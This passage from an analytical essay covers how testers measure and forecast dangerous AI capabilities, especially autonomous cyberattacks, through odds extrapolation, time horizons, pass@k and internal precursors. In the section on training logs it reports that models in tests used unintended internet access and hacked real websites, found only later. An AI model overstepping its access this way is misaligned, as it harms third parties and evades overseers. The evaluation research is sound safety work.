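| "Zero Energy" (AISI) | 0% | 100% of completed runs |

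The same change of model looks like a small improvement, a doubling, a leap or no change at all, depending on the test. The short tasks were mostly too easy to show much difference, and the elite challenges were too hard. A jump on one test is therefore weak evidence that a capability appeared suddenly.

Improvement on the short tasks could still help explain the leap. If an attack has twenty steps, like the answers in the earlier example, a rise from 85% to nearly 100% on each step could take a model from almost never completing the attack to usually completing it. But that example assumes a model cannot recover from a mistake, which is too pessimistic for a system that can try again. The short tasks may also be easier than the steps of a real attack.

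GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. This could mean that the newer model had a skill the older one lacked, or only that it searched better. Running GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly on the same targets would help distinguish these explanations, because even a few successes would show that it had some ability to find the flaws.

The long scenarios provide the best evidence of a middle stage. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of the ten at least once, but its average success rate was 59%, so it failed about a third of its attempts on those nine. Epoch AI lists results on the same benchmark for other companies' models, and Irregular confirmed that the results are comparable. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored 0%, while Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 scored 16.6%, 29.2% and 36.7%. With OpenAI's models included,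 the scores cover most of the range from 0% to 59%, with no apparent split between models that fail and models that succeed.

An average over ten scenarios would look fairly smooth even if the score for each scenario rose abruptly, so the individual scores would be more useful. The models also come from different companies and have different designs and training data, so their scores do not show how any one model developed.

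Official assessments tend to emphasise sudden jumps in capability. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre titled its response *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cyber capability, and GPT-6 Astra is in the next category, "Critical". One way to reach that category is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help. These assessments may be right about the danger, but a rating based on thresholds rises in steps even if the underlying ability grows smoothly. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

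### Why biology is harder to measure

Cyber results may be a poor guide to other hazards. AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its comparison of open and closed models on cyber tasks. Biology also differs from cyber in ways that affect what testers can observe.

In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI concludes from its analysis of cybersecurity and biology threats that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps. Testers can run a whole cyberattack inside a computer and repeat it as often as their budget allows, but in biology a person usually has to do the physical work. Written tests can measure what a model knows, but high scores do not establish that someone with the model's help could complete the chain.

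Human-uplift studies try to measure this by comparing people with and without access to a model. Each participant provides only one slow, expensive attempt, so rare successes are very hard to detect. Suppose a model triples the share of people who can complete a difficult task, from 2% to 6%. In a study with 50 people in each group, the group with the model would still do no better than the other about 22% of the time.

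A series of such studies could therefore show no effect for several models and then a clear one, even if the models' usefulness had grown steadily. Conversely, scores on written tests may rise smoothly while the practical benefit stays at zero, because nearly everyone still fails at a step the tests leave out, such as one that requires manual skill. Measuring the average number of steps completed would help here too, since participants who never finish may still get further with one model than with its predecessor.

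## Forecasting when a dangerous capability will arrive

A forecaster who uses a few test scores to predict when a dangerous capability will arrive has to assume how capabilities change from one model to the next. If models acquire them through overlapping strategies, a model that is close to being dangerous already succeeds occasionally, so the forecaster can measure that small success rate and extrapolate it. If models acquire them in discrete steps, there may be nothing to measure until the capability arrives.

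### Extrapolating a small success rate

It is better to extrapolate the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) than the success rate. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot keep growing by a constant factor. Suppose that the current model succeeds once in a thousand attempts and that the odds rise tenfold with each generation.

| Generation | Odds of success | Success rate |
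|---|---|---|
| Current | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| Second | 10 to 999 | 1% |
| Third | 100 to 999 | 9% |
| Fourth | 1,000 to 999 | 50% |
| Fifth | 10,000 to 999 | 91% |

With ten attempts per model, a tester would most likely see no successes from the first two models, none or one from the third, and about five from the fourth. A forecaster who had measured the first model's 0.1% success rate would have expected the rise three generations before it happened.

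The starting rate does not have to be very accurate. If a tester sees three successes in 3,000 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.3%. If the odds of success rise tenfold per generation, that range puts the 50% mark between 2.5 and 3.7 generations away. The growth rate matters more. Starting from 0.1%, reaching 50% takes 4.3 generations if the odds rise fivefold per generation and 2.3 if they rise twentyfold.

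The growth rate is also harder to measure. Measuring it requires results from at least two model generations, and the one before the current model would have succeeded only once in 10,000 attempts on average. A tester who made 10,000 attempts with that older model would still have a 37% chance of seeing no success. In practice, forecasters have to use the growth rate from easier tasks and hope it also applies here.

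### Estimating when a missing skill will appear

If a model lacks a skill altogether, its score of zero is little help in predicting when the skill will appear. The forecaster has to estimate how rare the skill is and what else it depends on, then give the probability that it will appear at each scale.

Suppose the current model has learned the 10,000 most useful quanta, and the missing skill ranks somewhere between 10,000th and 10 millionth, with each tenfold range equally likely. In the quantization model, a tenfold increase in parameters covers one range. The skill therefore has a one-in-three chance of appearing with the first increase. If it doesn't appear, the chance is one in two for the second increase, and if that fails too, the third is certain to produce it. On these assumptions, each failure makes success at the next step more likely. If a forecaster also allows a 50% chance that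 the skill ranks below 10 millionth or that no model will ever learn it, the chances for the three increases become one in six, then one in five, then one in four.

If a model with the skill succeeds half the time, the true success rate at the first increase will be either zero or 50%. The average forecast is 17%, a rate no model would have. A forecaster should therefore report the chance that the skill appears separately from the success rate once it has appeared.

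Prerequisites can change the estimate a lot. If the task also requires a second skill, and the next model has an independent 50% chance of learning it, the one-in-three chance falls to one in six. If a separate test shows that the current model already has the second skill, the estimate returns to one in three.

A developer could replace some of this guesswork with repeated training runs like those of Zhao and colleagues. It could train many small models at several sizes, count how many at each size acquire the skill, and extrapolate the odds that a larger model would acquire it. The arithmetic would be the same as in the tenfold example, but 9% would mean that about one model in eleven has the skill, rather than that every model succeeds on one attempt in eleven.

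### When nobody has found the useful strategy yet

The tenfold forecast works only if the current model already has the strategy that will eventually succeed. Suppose the current model fails all of 10,000 attempts. Its true success rate is then probably below 0.03%, and tenfold growth in the odds would give at most 0.3%, 3% and 23% over the next three generations. These limits don't hold if the model has never used the winning strategy, because its odds of success are zero and multiplying them by ten leaves them at zero. The growth rate also can't predict when a model will discover the strategy. If the next model discovers it early in training and reinforcement learning makes it common before release, that model could succeed half the time.

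Early successes can also come from the wrong strategy. In the network example, published attack tools might work once in a thousand attempts because somebody occasionally forgets to update a machine. Better use of those tools might raise the success rate to 1%, but no further, because the other 99% of networks have no such machine. A forecaster who extrapolated from 0.1% and 1% to 9% and 50% would expect danger too early. If the rate then stalled at 1%, the same forecaster might expect danger too late, because a model could start finding unknown flaws in the meantime.

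On the mixed account, a forecast depends on both how likely models are to discover a strategy and how fast it then spreads. Suppose that each new generation has a 25% chance of discovering the strategy, and that after discovery the success rate starts at 0.1% and passes through the same stages as in the table. No model can reach a 50% success rate within three generations. The chance that one does within four generations is 25%, and within six it is 58%. If the whole spread happens inside one training run, the chance that the next model reaches 50% is 25%. Outsiders have no data on how often models discover strategies or how fast strategies spread.

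### Time horizons

A forecaster can avoid relying on a single task by measuring how a model's success rate varies with task difficulty. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the non-profit AI evaluator METR, uses over a hundred software tasks and measures their difficulty by how long human experts need to complete them. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

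The usual way to estimate a horizon is to fit an S-shaped curve, in which

odds of success on a task of length t = (h / t)^β

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. If β is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon has one-to-four odds of completing an eight-hour task, or a 20% chance, and doubling h doubles the odds on every task. A steady trend in time horizons is therefore the tenfold-odds forecast applied to all tasks at once, with each tenfold rise in the odds taking about 3.3 doublings of h.

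This lets forecasters predict when a model will first complete a task that none has completed yet. But they have to assume that longer tasks require more of the same abilities, which the discrete-skill account disputes.

AISI uses the method for cyber tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months. In the tenfold example, going from 0.1% to 50% takes about ten doublings if β is 1, so the revision would have cut the wait from about 80 months to 47.

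Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI had estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. From that starting point, the slower trend would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours in 39 months, and the faster one in 23. About half a year after Sonnet 4.5's release, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend, and six tasks is a small number, but that does not explain a difference of more than a year.

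AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are a one-off or the start of a faster trend. AISI's longest test task takes an expert 12 hours, so the tests cannot show how much longer a task the models could complete. Experts had timed just over a third of the tasks, and the other times were estimates. The 4.7-month figure did not depend much on any single model, since leaving one out gave between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It was also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's results for software. But the next model may not follow the same trend.

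ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how errors in the human times would affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 4.2 months, that would shift the date at which a model reaches a given horizon by about five months. The doubling time could also be biased if METR's harder tasks went to stronger experts, because those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert.

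A more serious objection is that the tasks may not resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 21 months, but Naam says the gap is growing. Some cyberattacks may be closer to the benchmarks than to research work, because it is usually obvious whether a break-in has succeeded.

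METR has since tried to include messier work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated its measurements in November 2026. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. To predict when a dangerous capability will arrive, a forecaster therefore has to decide how much it depends on judgement, which a single time horizon cannot show.

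### Extrapolating to more attempts

Testers can sometimes forecast successes that are too rare to see in testing. Their methods mostly predict what a fixed model will do over many more attempts, not what its successor will do.

Forecasting requires more than an average success rate, because the average doesn't show how successes are spread across tasks. Suppose two models each succeed on 1% of attempts at a set of 100 tasks. The first has a 1% chance on every task, while the second always solves one task and never solves the others. With 100 attempts per task, the first model should solve about 63 tasks and the second still only one.

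Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, therefore estimated the whole spread of success rates. They assumed it follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between zero and one, and chose the curve that best fitted the observed successes and failures. They also spent more attempts on the hardest tasks, since easy ones provide little information about rare success. The usual alternative is to fit a straight line to pass@k on logarithmic scales and extend it. This can be inaccurate because the points on the line all come from the same attempts, and because the pattern at small k may not continue. When Kazdan and colleagues compared the forecasts with the results of 10,000 attempts per problem, theirs were at least as good as the alternatives in every case.

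These forecasts still depend heavily on the assumed curve. If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it will fail 16 times in a row about 98% of the time, so 16 attempts usually can't distinguish that task from one the model can never solve. Yet over 1,000 attempts, the model has a 63% chance of solving it at least once. Singh and Singh (2026) proved in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that adding more tasks does not generally remove this ambiguity. If every task gets the same limited number of attempts, different spreads of success rates can produce identical results up to that limit and diverge beyond it.

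They calculated this uncertainty for four combinations of models and tests in mathematics and programming. With 16 attempts per task, even an unlimited number of tasks would leave the share still unsolved after 1,000 attempts uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in the best case and more than 2,600 in the worst. More attempts per task greatly reduced the uncertainty in some cases, but the beta-distribution forecast could still be badly wrong.

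An AI agent's chance of success depends on both the number of attempts it gets and the length of each attempt. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines pass@(k,T), where k is the number of attempts and T is the number of rounds in which the agent can act and see the result. More attempts cannot produce some of the gains that come from a larger T, because an agent cannot guess information that it has to look up. A forecast for k attempts at a small T could therefore miss an attack that requires a long investigation.

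### Forecasting rare harmful answers

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied a related problem. A model may give no harmful answers in a test of a thousand requests but still give a few after release, when it answers billions. Each request has some probability of producing a harmful answer, and Jones and colleagues could measure this probability even when it was tiny. They found that the highest probability in a set of requests grows predictably with the size of the set.

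In their formula, the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests rises tenfold. For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The exponent of ten has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. Shrinking it by a third again gives −2.67 for 10,000 requests, a probability of about 0.2%. The probability is 1.7% for 100,000 requests and 6.5% for a million. To make a real forecast, Jones and colleagues fitted this pattern to the ten riskiest requests in the test.

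A Claude model wrote requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Across different models and numbers of requests, forecasts of the highest probability that any one request would get the instructions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when 900 requests were used to forecast the result for 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Similar forecasts worked for multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being switched off.

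The result supports the idea that rare behaviour can give warning of more common behaviour, but these models mostly had the relevant knowledge and usually withheld it. Jones and colleagues could also calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer directly, without waiting for the model to produce it. This isn't possible for a cyberattack with many steps, because there are too many ways to carry it out. They also assumed that later requests would resemble the test requests, but an attacker can adapt.

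None of these methods can predict what further training will do. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that pass@k neither predicts nor limits a model's performance after training. A forecaster who knows how the current model would do in a million attempts still needs a separate reason to expect a particular growth rate or a new strategy in the next model.

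### Predicting emergence from weaker models

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues studied the harder case, in which every available model still scores no better than chance. They found that fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task, made the ability appear in weaker models, and that using more examples made it appear in weaker models still. By measuring this shift, they could estimate the point at which the ability would appear without fine-tuning.

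They described a model's score on a task as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the loss from the model's original training, B is roughly the score from guessing, and A sets how fast the score improves. The score stays at B until the loss falls below E, the point of emergence. With D fine-tuning examples, E follows

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

Snell and colleagues estimated the constants k, α and C from many fine-tuned models. They then set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the onset for models without fine-tuning.

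They tested this on OpenLLaMA, a public series of models. They made the predictions using only checkpoints from the 3-billion-parameter model, then checked them against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. All four predictions fell within 0.1 of the true loss at onset. To see how much warning the method gives, they repeated it using only earlier checkpoints.

| Task | Furthest successful prediction, in training compute |
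|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge questions) | 4.3 times ahead |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times ahead |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times ahead |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times ahead |

If developers quadruple their training compute every year, the best of these results gives about a year of warning and the worst less than six months. These figures slightly overstate the warning, because on GSM8K one prediction between two successful ones narrowly failed. By comparison, OpenAI had predicted some scores from models with a thousandth of the compute, but only on tasks where small models already had some success.

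Snell and colleagues also tried a programming test called APPS, which Meta's LLaMA 2 models almost always failed. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest LLaMA 2 model has only 70 billion, so nobody could check the prediction.

The method is not evidence for discrete skills, even though its formula has a sharp corner at E. Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the weaker model already has or speeds up a change that would otherwise come later. The first possibility would fit the overlapping-strategies account, since fine-tuning would be making a rare strategy common. The method also needs examples of the task done correctly, which for a dangerous capability may not exist or may be too risky to collect.

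A more recent approach forecasts individual training runs. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their seeds. Howe tracked when each one developed a head that attends to the previous token, which helps a model continue a repeated sequence. The order in which these heads appeared predicted the order in which the runs acquired the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median warning was 975 steps, or about 15% of training.

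This is what a forecaster would want if abilities appear suddenly at times that depend on chance. But in an artificial language where attending to the previous token was useful for another reason, the precursor raised a false alarm in all ten runs that Howe had prevented from acquiring the ability. Combining the precursor with other parts of the mechanism removed the false alarms. To do the same for cyberattacks, researchers would first have to find out which internal mechanisms an attack requires.

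### How past forecasts turned out

The clearest scores come from a survey of 421 people, most early in their AI careers, who made forecasts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results. The last two columns convert the scores to odds, which are only a rough guide because each score is an average over many tasks.

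| Test | At the start | Forecast | Result | Expected growth in odds | Actual growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 3.0 times | 8.5 times |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 4.6 times | 8.2 times |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 2.1 times | 2.2 times |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 2.9 times | 1.7 times |

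For FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, the starting scores include results from OpenAI's o3 model, which were released as the survey was beginning. Before o3, the best FrontierMath score was 2%.

The forecast was furthest off in cybersecurity, where it was too low. According to Epoch AI, some forecasters had not extrapolated the existing trend, and some had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast was too high. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used a formal method and also predicted too high a score on that test. It extrapolated a general measure of ability from release dates and used it to predict scores on particular tests. It predicted that the best agents would score 87% at the start of 2026, and warned that this might be too cautious.

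Forecasts about biology are harder to score because there are fewer measurements. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from "medium" to "high" during 2025. The median forecaster gave this a 30% chance, and it happened. Many forecasters had doubted that models could design new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right, but a "high" rating also covered substantial help for people with only basic training. Epoch AI also cites a study in which biology experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, greatly underestimated how much models would help.

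An event happening after being forecast at 30% is weak evidence that the forecast was bad. The survey also gave a 60% chance to a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% to one for model autonomy, and both happened. If the three events were independent, these forecasts gave about a 12% chance that all of them would happen. As with OpenAI's cyber ratings, a move to a higher category is not by itself evidence of a sudden gain in ability.

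*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more direct way to forecast harmful assistance. It defines uplift as people's performance with a model divided by their performance without it. Studies of older models would show how uplift relates to benchmark scores, and forecasters could then quickly estimate a new model's uplift from its scores. Nobody has yet tested the proposal. Its estimates could be wrong if users get stuck at a practical step that the benchmarks leave out.

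In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored a wider set of forecasts about AI in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd (2026) found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had done better but still underestimated it, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath was 32% by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

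The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, which still awaits formal validation. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

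Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over AI research within about two years. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised that estimate to about 75%.

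### Whether the misses favour either account

A forecaster can miss by a wide margin even when nothing changes suddenly, for example by expecting the odds of success to rise threefold per generation when they actually rise tenfold.

| Generation | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Second | 0.3% | 1% |
| Third | 0.9% | 9% |
| Fourth | 2.6% | 50% |

By the fourth generation, the forecaster expects 2.6% and sees 50%. This would look like a leap to anyone who had not measured the second and third models carefully. AISI's revision from 8 months to 4.7 months reflects an error of this kind. The horizon grew faster than AISI had thought, but that is not evidence that any ability arrived in a discrete step.

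Todd's explanation of the misses also concerns growth rates. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also overlooked that, on a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Both mistakes would have led Todd to underestimate the speed of progress on either account of learning.

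Progress was faster than most people expected in mathematics, cybersecurity and computer use. Revenue, which is not a skill, also grew faster than forecast. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it was already $100 billion by July. If discrete skills had caused the misses, we would expect a few tasks to be far ahead of the forecast and others to be on it or behind. A shared cause such as more computing power, better training methods or heavier investment explains misses in all these areas more easily than many separate discoveries that happened to come early.

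AI may itself have become one of these causes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Newsroom America reports that AI may have doubled its speed. If capabilities also grew twice as fast, a doubling time of 4.7 months would fall to less than two and a half. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. The assessment also covers October 2026, so it cannot explain AISI's revision eight months earlier.

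The inputs to AI progress can also speed up in steps. AISI dates its 4.7-month trend from late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Developers discover a new training method of this kind suddenly, and it can raise the growth rate on many tasks at once, though each model might still improve gradually during training.

The record therefore gives little support to either account. To do better, forecasters would have to predict success rates on individual tasks. Suppose one model solves each of twenty hard tasks on 0.1% of attempts, the next solves each on 1%, and both accounts imply an average of about 9% for the model after that. If the odds grow smoothly, the third model should succeed on about 9% of attempts at most of the tasks. If skills switch on, it might succeed half the time on about three tasks and stay near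 1% on the rest.

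## Noticing a dangerous capability early

Success rates on individual tasks can also give early warning of a capability, provided that strategies overlap and rare successes come before reliable ones. If skills are discrete, a tester has to look inside the network for a precursor, a measurable change that comes before the capability appears in behaviour. On the mixed account, a precursor might give warning before the discovery, and rare successes would appear after it.

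### How many attempts a test needs

A test of n attempts includes at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for pass@k. The table shows this probability for the first four success rates in the tenfold-odds example.

| True success rate | 10 attempts | 300 attempts | 3,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 26% | 95% |
| 1% | 10% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 9% | 61% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
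| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Ten attempts turn this gradual rise into something close to a step, while 3,000 would very likely reveal even the weakest model's successes.

When every attempt fails, the useful number is the highest success rate that is still plausible. At 95% confidence, this is the rate at which n failures in a row would happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

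The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. After 300 failures, success rates up to about 1% remain plausible, and after 3,000, up to about 0.1%. For ten failures, the shortcut gives 30%, a little above the exact figure of 26%.

Pooling failures from different tasks can hide a danger. If a model fails all ten attempts at each of thirty tasks, its average success rate is probably below 1%, but its success rate on one of those tasks could still be 26%.

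Noticing a capability earlier requires more attempts. If the odds of success rise tenfold with each model generation, a developer who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one success needs 32 attempts one generation before the success rate reaches 50%, about 300 two generations before, and about 3,000 three generations before. The median cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's "Zero Energy" network was $168. At that price per attempt, these tests would cost roughly $5,400, $50,000 and $500,000. Failed runs may cost more, because they can continue until the budget runs out. Even so, the largest sum is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

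Developers also have records of far more attempts than any test provides. A model tries problems repeatedly during reinforcement learning, so its first successes may be in the training logs before anyone runs a test, but somebody has to look for them. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, describes tests in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three cases. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI. A random sample of 300 of the 141,006 cases would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of the three.

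### Tasks that only the hazardous method can solve

A larger test also produces more lucky successes. If published attack tools work once in a thousand attempts, a tester who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, even if the model never looks for unknown flaws.

Testers can reduce this problem by building tasks that leave only one way to succeed. To test the code strategy, they would update every machine and remove weak passwords. They can also run a control in which they fix the flaw the model is supposed to find. If the model still succeeds, it must have used another route or a flaw the testers did not know about, and the transcript should show which.

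If several methods can solve a task, the score may even fall as the dangerous one becomes more common. Suppose the tool strategy works 90% of the time on a poorly maintained network and never on a fully updated one, while the code strategy works equally well on both.

| | Poorly maintained network | Fully updated network |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.89 | 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 |
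| Successor | 0.20 × 0.9 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.66 | 0.20 × 0 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.48 |

On the poorly maintained network, the score drops from 89% to 66% while the share of attempts that use the code strategy rises from 2% to 80%. A developer who ran only that test might conclude that the successor was less dangerous.

A task of this kind may also lead a model to use a method it would otherwise neglect, as problems like 23 + 1 did for children who already knew how to count up from the larger number. Testers can also tell the model to read the network's software and look for an unknown flaw. If the older model then uses this code strategy on every attempt, its success rate rises from 1% to 50%, and the chance that ten attempts reveal the capability rises from 10% to 99.9%.

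Telling a model to use a particular method is probably the easiest way to find out whether it has a rare one, and the test is realistic because an attacker can give the same instruction. It also helps to distinguish discrete steps from overlapping strategies, because the instruction should make no difference if the older model lacks the skill altogether. But testers can ask only for methods they have already thought of.

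### Credit for part of an attack

Testers can also learn more from each attempt by scoring the intermediate steps. Suppose an attack has five stages, and a model gets through each one 25% of the time. It completes the whole attack on about 0.1% of attempts, so testers who run ten attempts have about a 1% chance of seeing a full success.

Now suppose the testers let the model start at each stage in turn, with the earlier stages already complete, and give it ten attempts at each. They have a 94% chance of seeing at least one success at any given stage, and a 75% chance of seeing at least one at each of the five. They learn much more from these fifty short attempts than from ten full ones, since they would need about 3,000 full attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing even one complete attack.

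Multiplying the success rates for the stages gives only a rough estimate for the whole attack. If there are five stages and each estimated rate is double the true one, the product is 32 times too high. The stages may also be harder in sequence than when tested separately, because a model that starts in the middle has not used up part of its budget or made mistakes that cause trouble later.

The choice of which steps earn credit matters because both strategies in the network example might begin by mapping the network. Success at this step would not show which strategy the model can carry out. Finding the unknown flaw is much stronger evidence that the model can carry out the code strategy.

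Testing each stage separately is also useful on the discrete-skill account, because it shows which necessary skills a model still lacks, though not when the model will acquire the last one.

### A precursor inside the network

The most thorough test of an internal precursor so far concerns the ability to continue a repeated sequence, which Baherwani and colleagues saw appear suddenly. This ability depends on two attention heads, a previous-token head and an induction head that finds and copies the token that should come next.

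*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a study of 34 transformers in which every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed at the same time, after previous-token heads had developed.

Howe used previous-token heads to forecast when each of 30 two-layer networks, trained on the same artificial language, would acquire the ability. Each warning came when the previous-token score of a head in the first layer, a measure of how strongly it attends to the preceding token, reached 0.10. The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the warnings came 825 to 1,125 steps earlier, with a median of 975. The forecasts also predicted almost exactly the order in which the networks acquired the ability.

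Two simpler signals gave much less warning. A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, but its median warning was only 50 steps, so it mostly detected the change as it happened. The networks also became slightly better at copying before the jump, but this improvement did not predict when the jump would come (correlation −0.03). For an ability like this one, a test that gives partial credit could show that a change had begun, but not how soon the ability would arrive.

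To test for false alarms, Howe also trained 15 networks that could not acquire the ability. Ten learned from a version of the language without repetitions, and five had only one layer. The alarm did not sound for any of the 15.

Howe then fixed the rule in advance and tested it on new runs. The rule predicted that the ability would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. The prediction was correct in all ten runs with wider networks and fewer repetitions, and in nine of ten with a different artificial language. Neither test produced a false alarm, although each included only three runs that could not acquire the ability.

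The fixed delay did not hold when training settings changed. When Howe halved the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the parameters, the warning became 2.27 times as long. Halving the number of examples per step had a similar effect. The alarm's timing was more stable as a proportion of the steps needed for the ability to appear, with a median of 84% across 80 runs. Howe therefore wrote a new rule, which predicted that the ability would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm. In a third blind test, with a new learning rate, the rule was correct in all five runs.

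If the same proportion held for a large model that acquired an ability on day 60 of training, the alarm would sound around day 51. That would leave enough time for further tests, but nobody knows whether the proportion holds for other abilities or for larger models.

### Alarms that sound for the wrong reason

The simple alarm failed all ten times in a language that Howe designed to defeat it, where previous-token heads had another use. Several abilities can depend on the same component, so its appearance does not show which of them will develop.

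The combined alarm solved this problem by requiring two signs at the same test: the previous-token head and a slight improvement in copying. In ten networks that acquired the ability, the alarm perfectly predicted the order in which they acquired it, with a median warning of 1,900 steps. Early behaviour therefore helped confirm which ability was developing, although it was useless by itself for predicting when the ability would appear.

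Across these experiments, the appropriate version of the alarm gave no false alarms in the 33 networks that could not acquire the ability. By the 3/n rule, the false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 9%. At that rate, a developer who used a separate, independent alarm for each of twenty capabilities would get at least one false alarm 85% of the time.

Alarms designed to avoid false warnings may also be less reliable when training methods change. Howe studied this in 466 runs involving grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later becomes able to solve new ones. An alarm that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps with few false alarms. When Howe changed the training method, the warning time collapsed because the signals that had prevented false alarms no longer behaved the same way. A simpler alarm kept working but was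 more prone to false alarms. This is a serious problem for developers, who often change how they train their models.

Howe's forecasts for language models cover one ability in very small networks. Public models provide a partial check. In OLMo-2, the previous-token head had formed after one billion tokens, when the copying ability was still absent. But public checkpoints are far apart, and there is usually only one run per set of settings.

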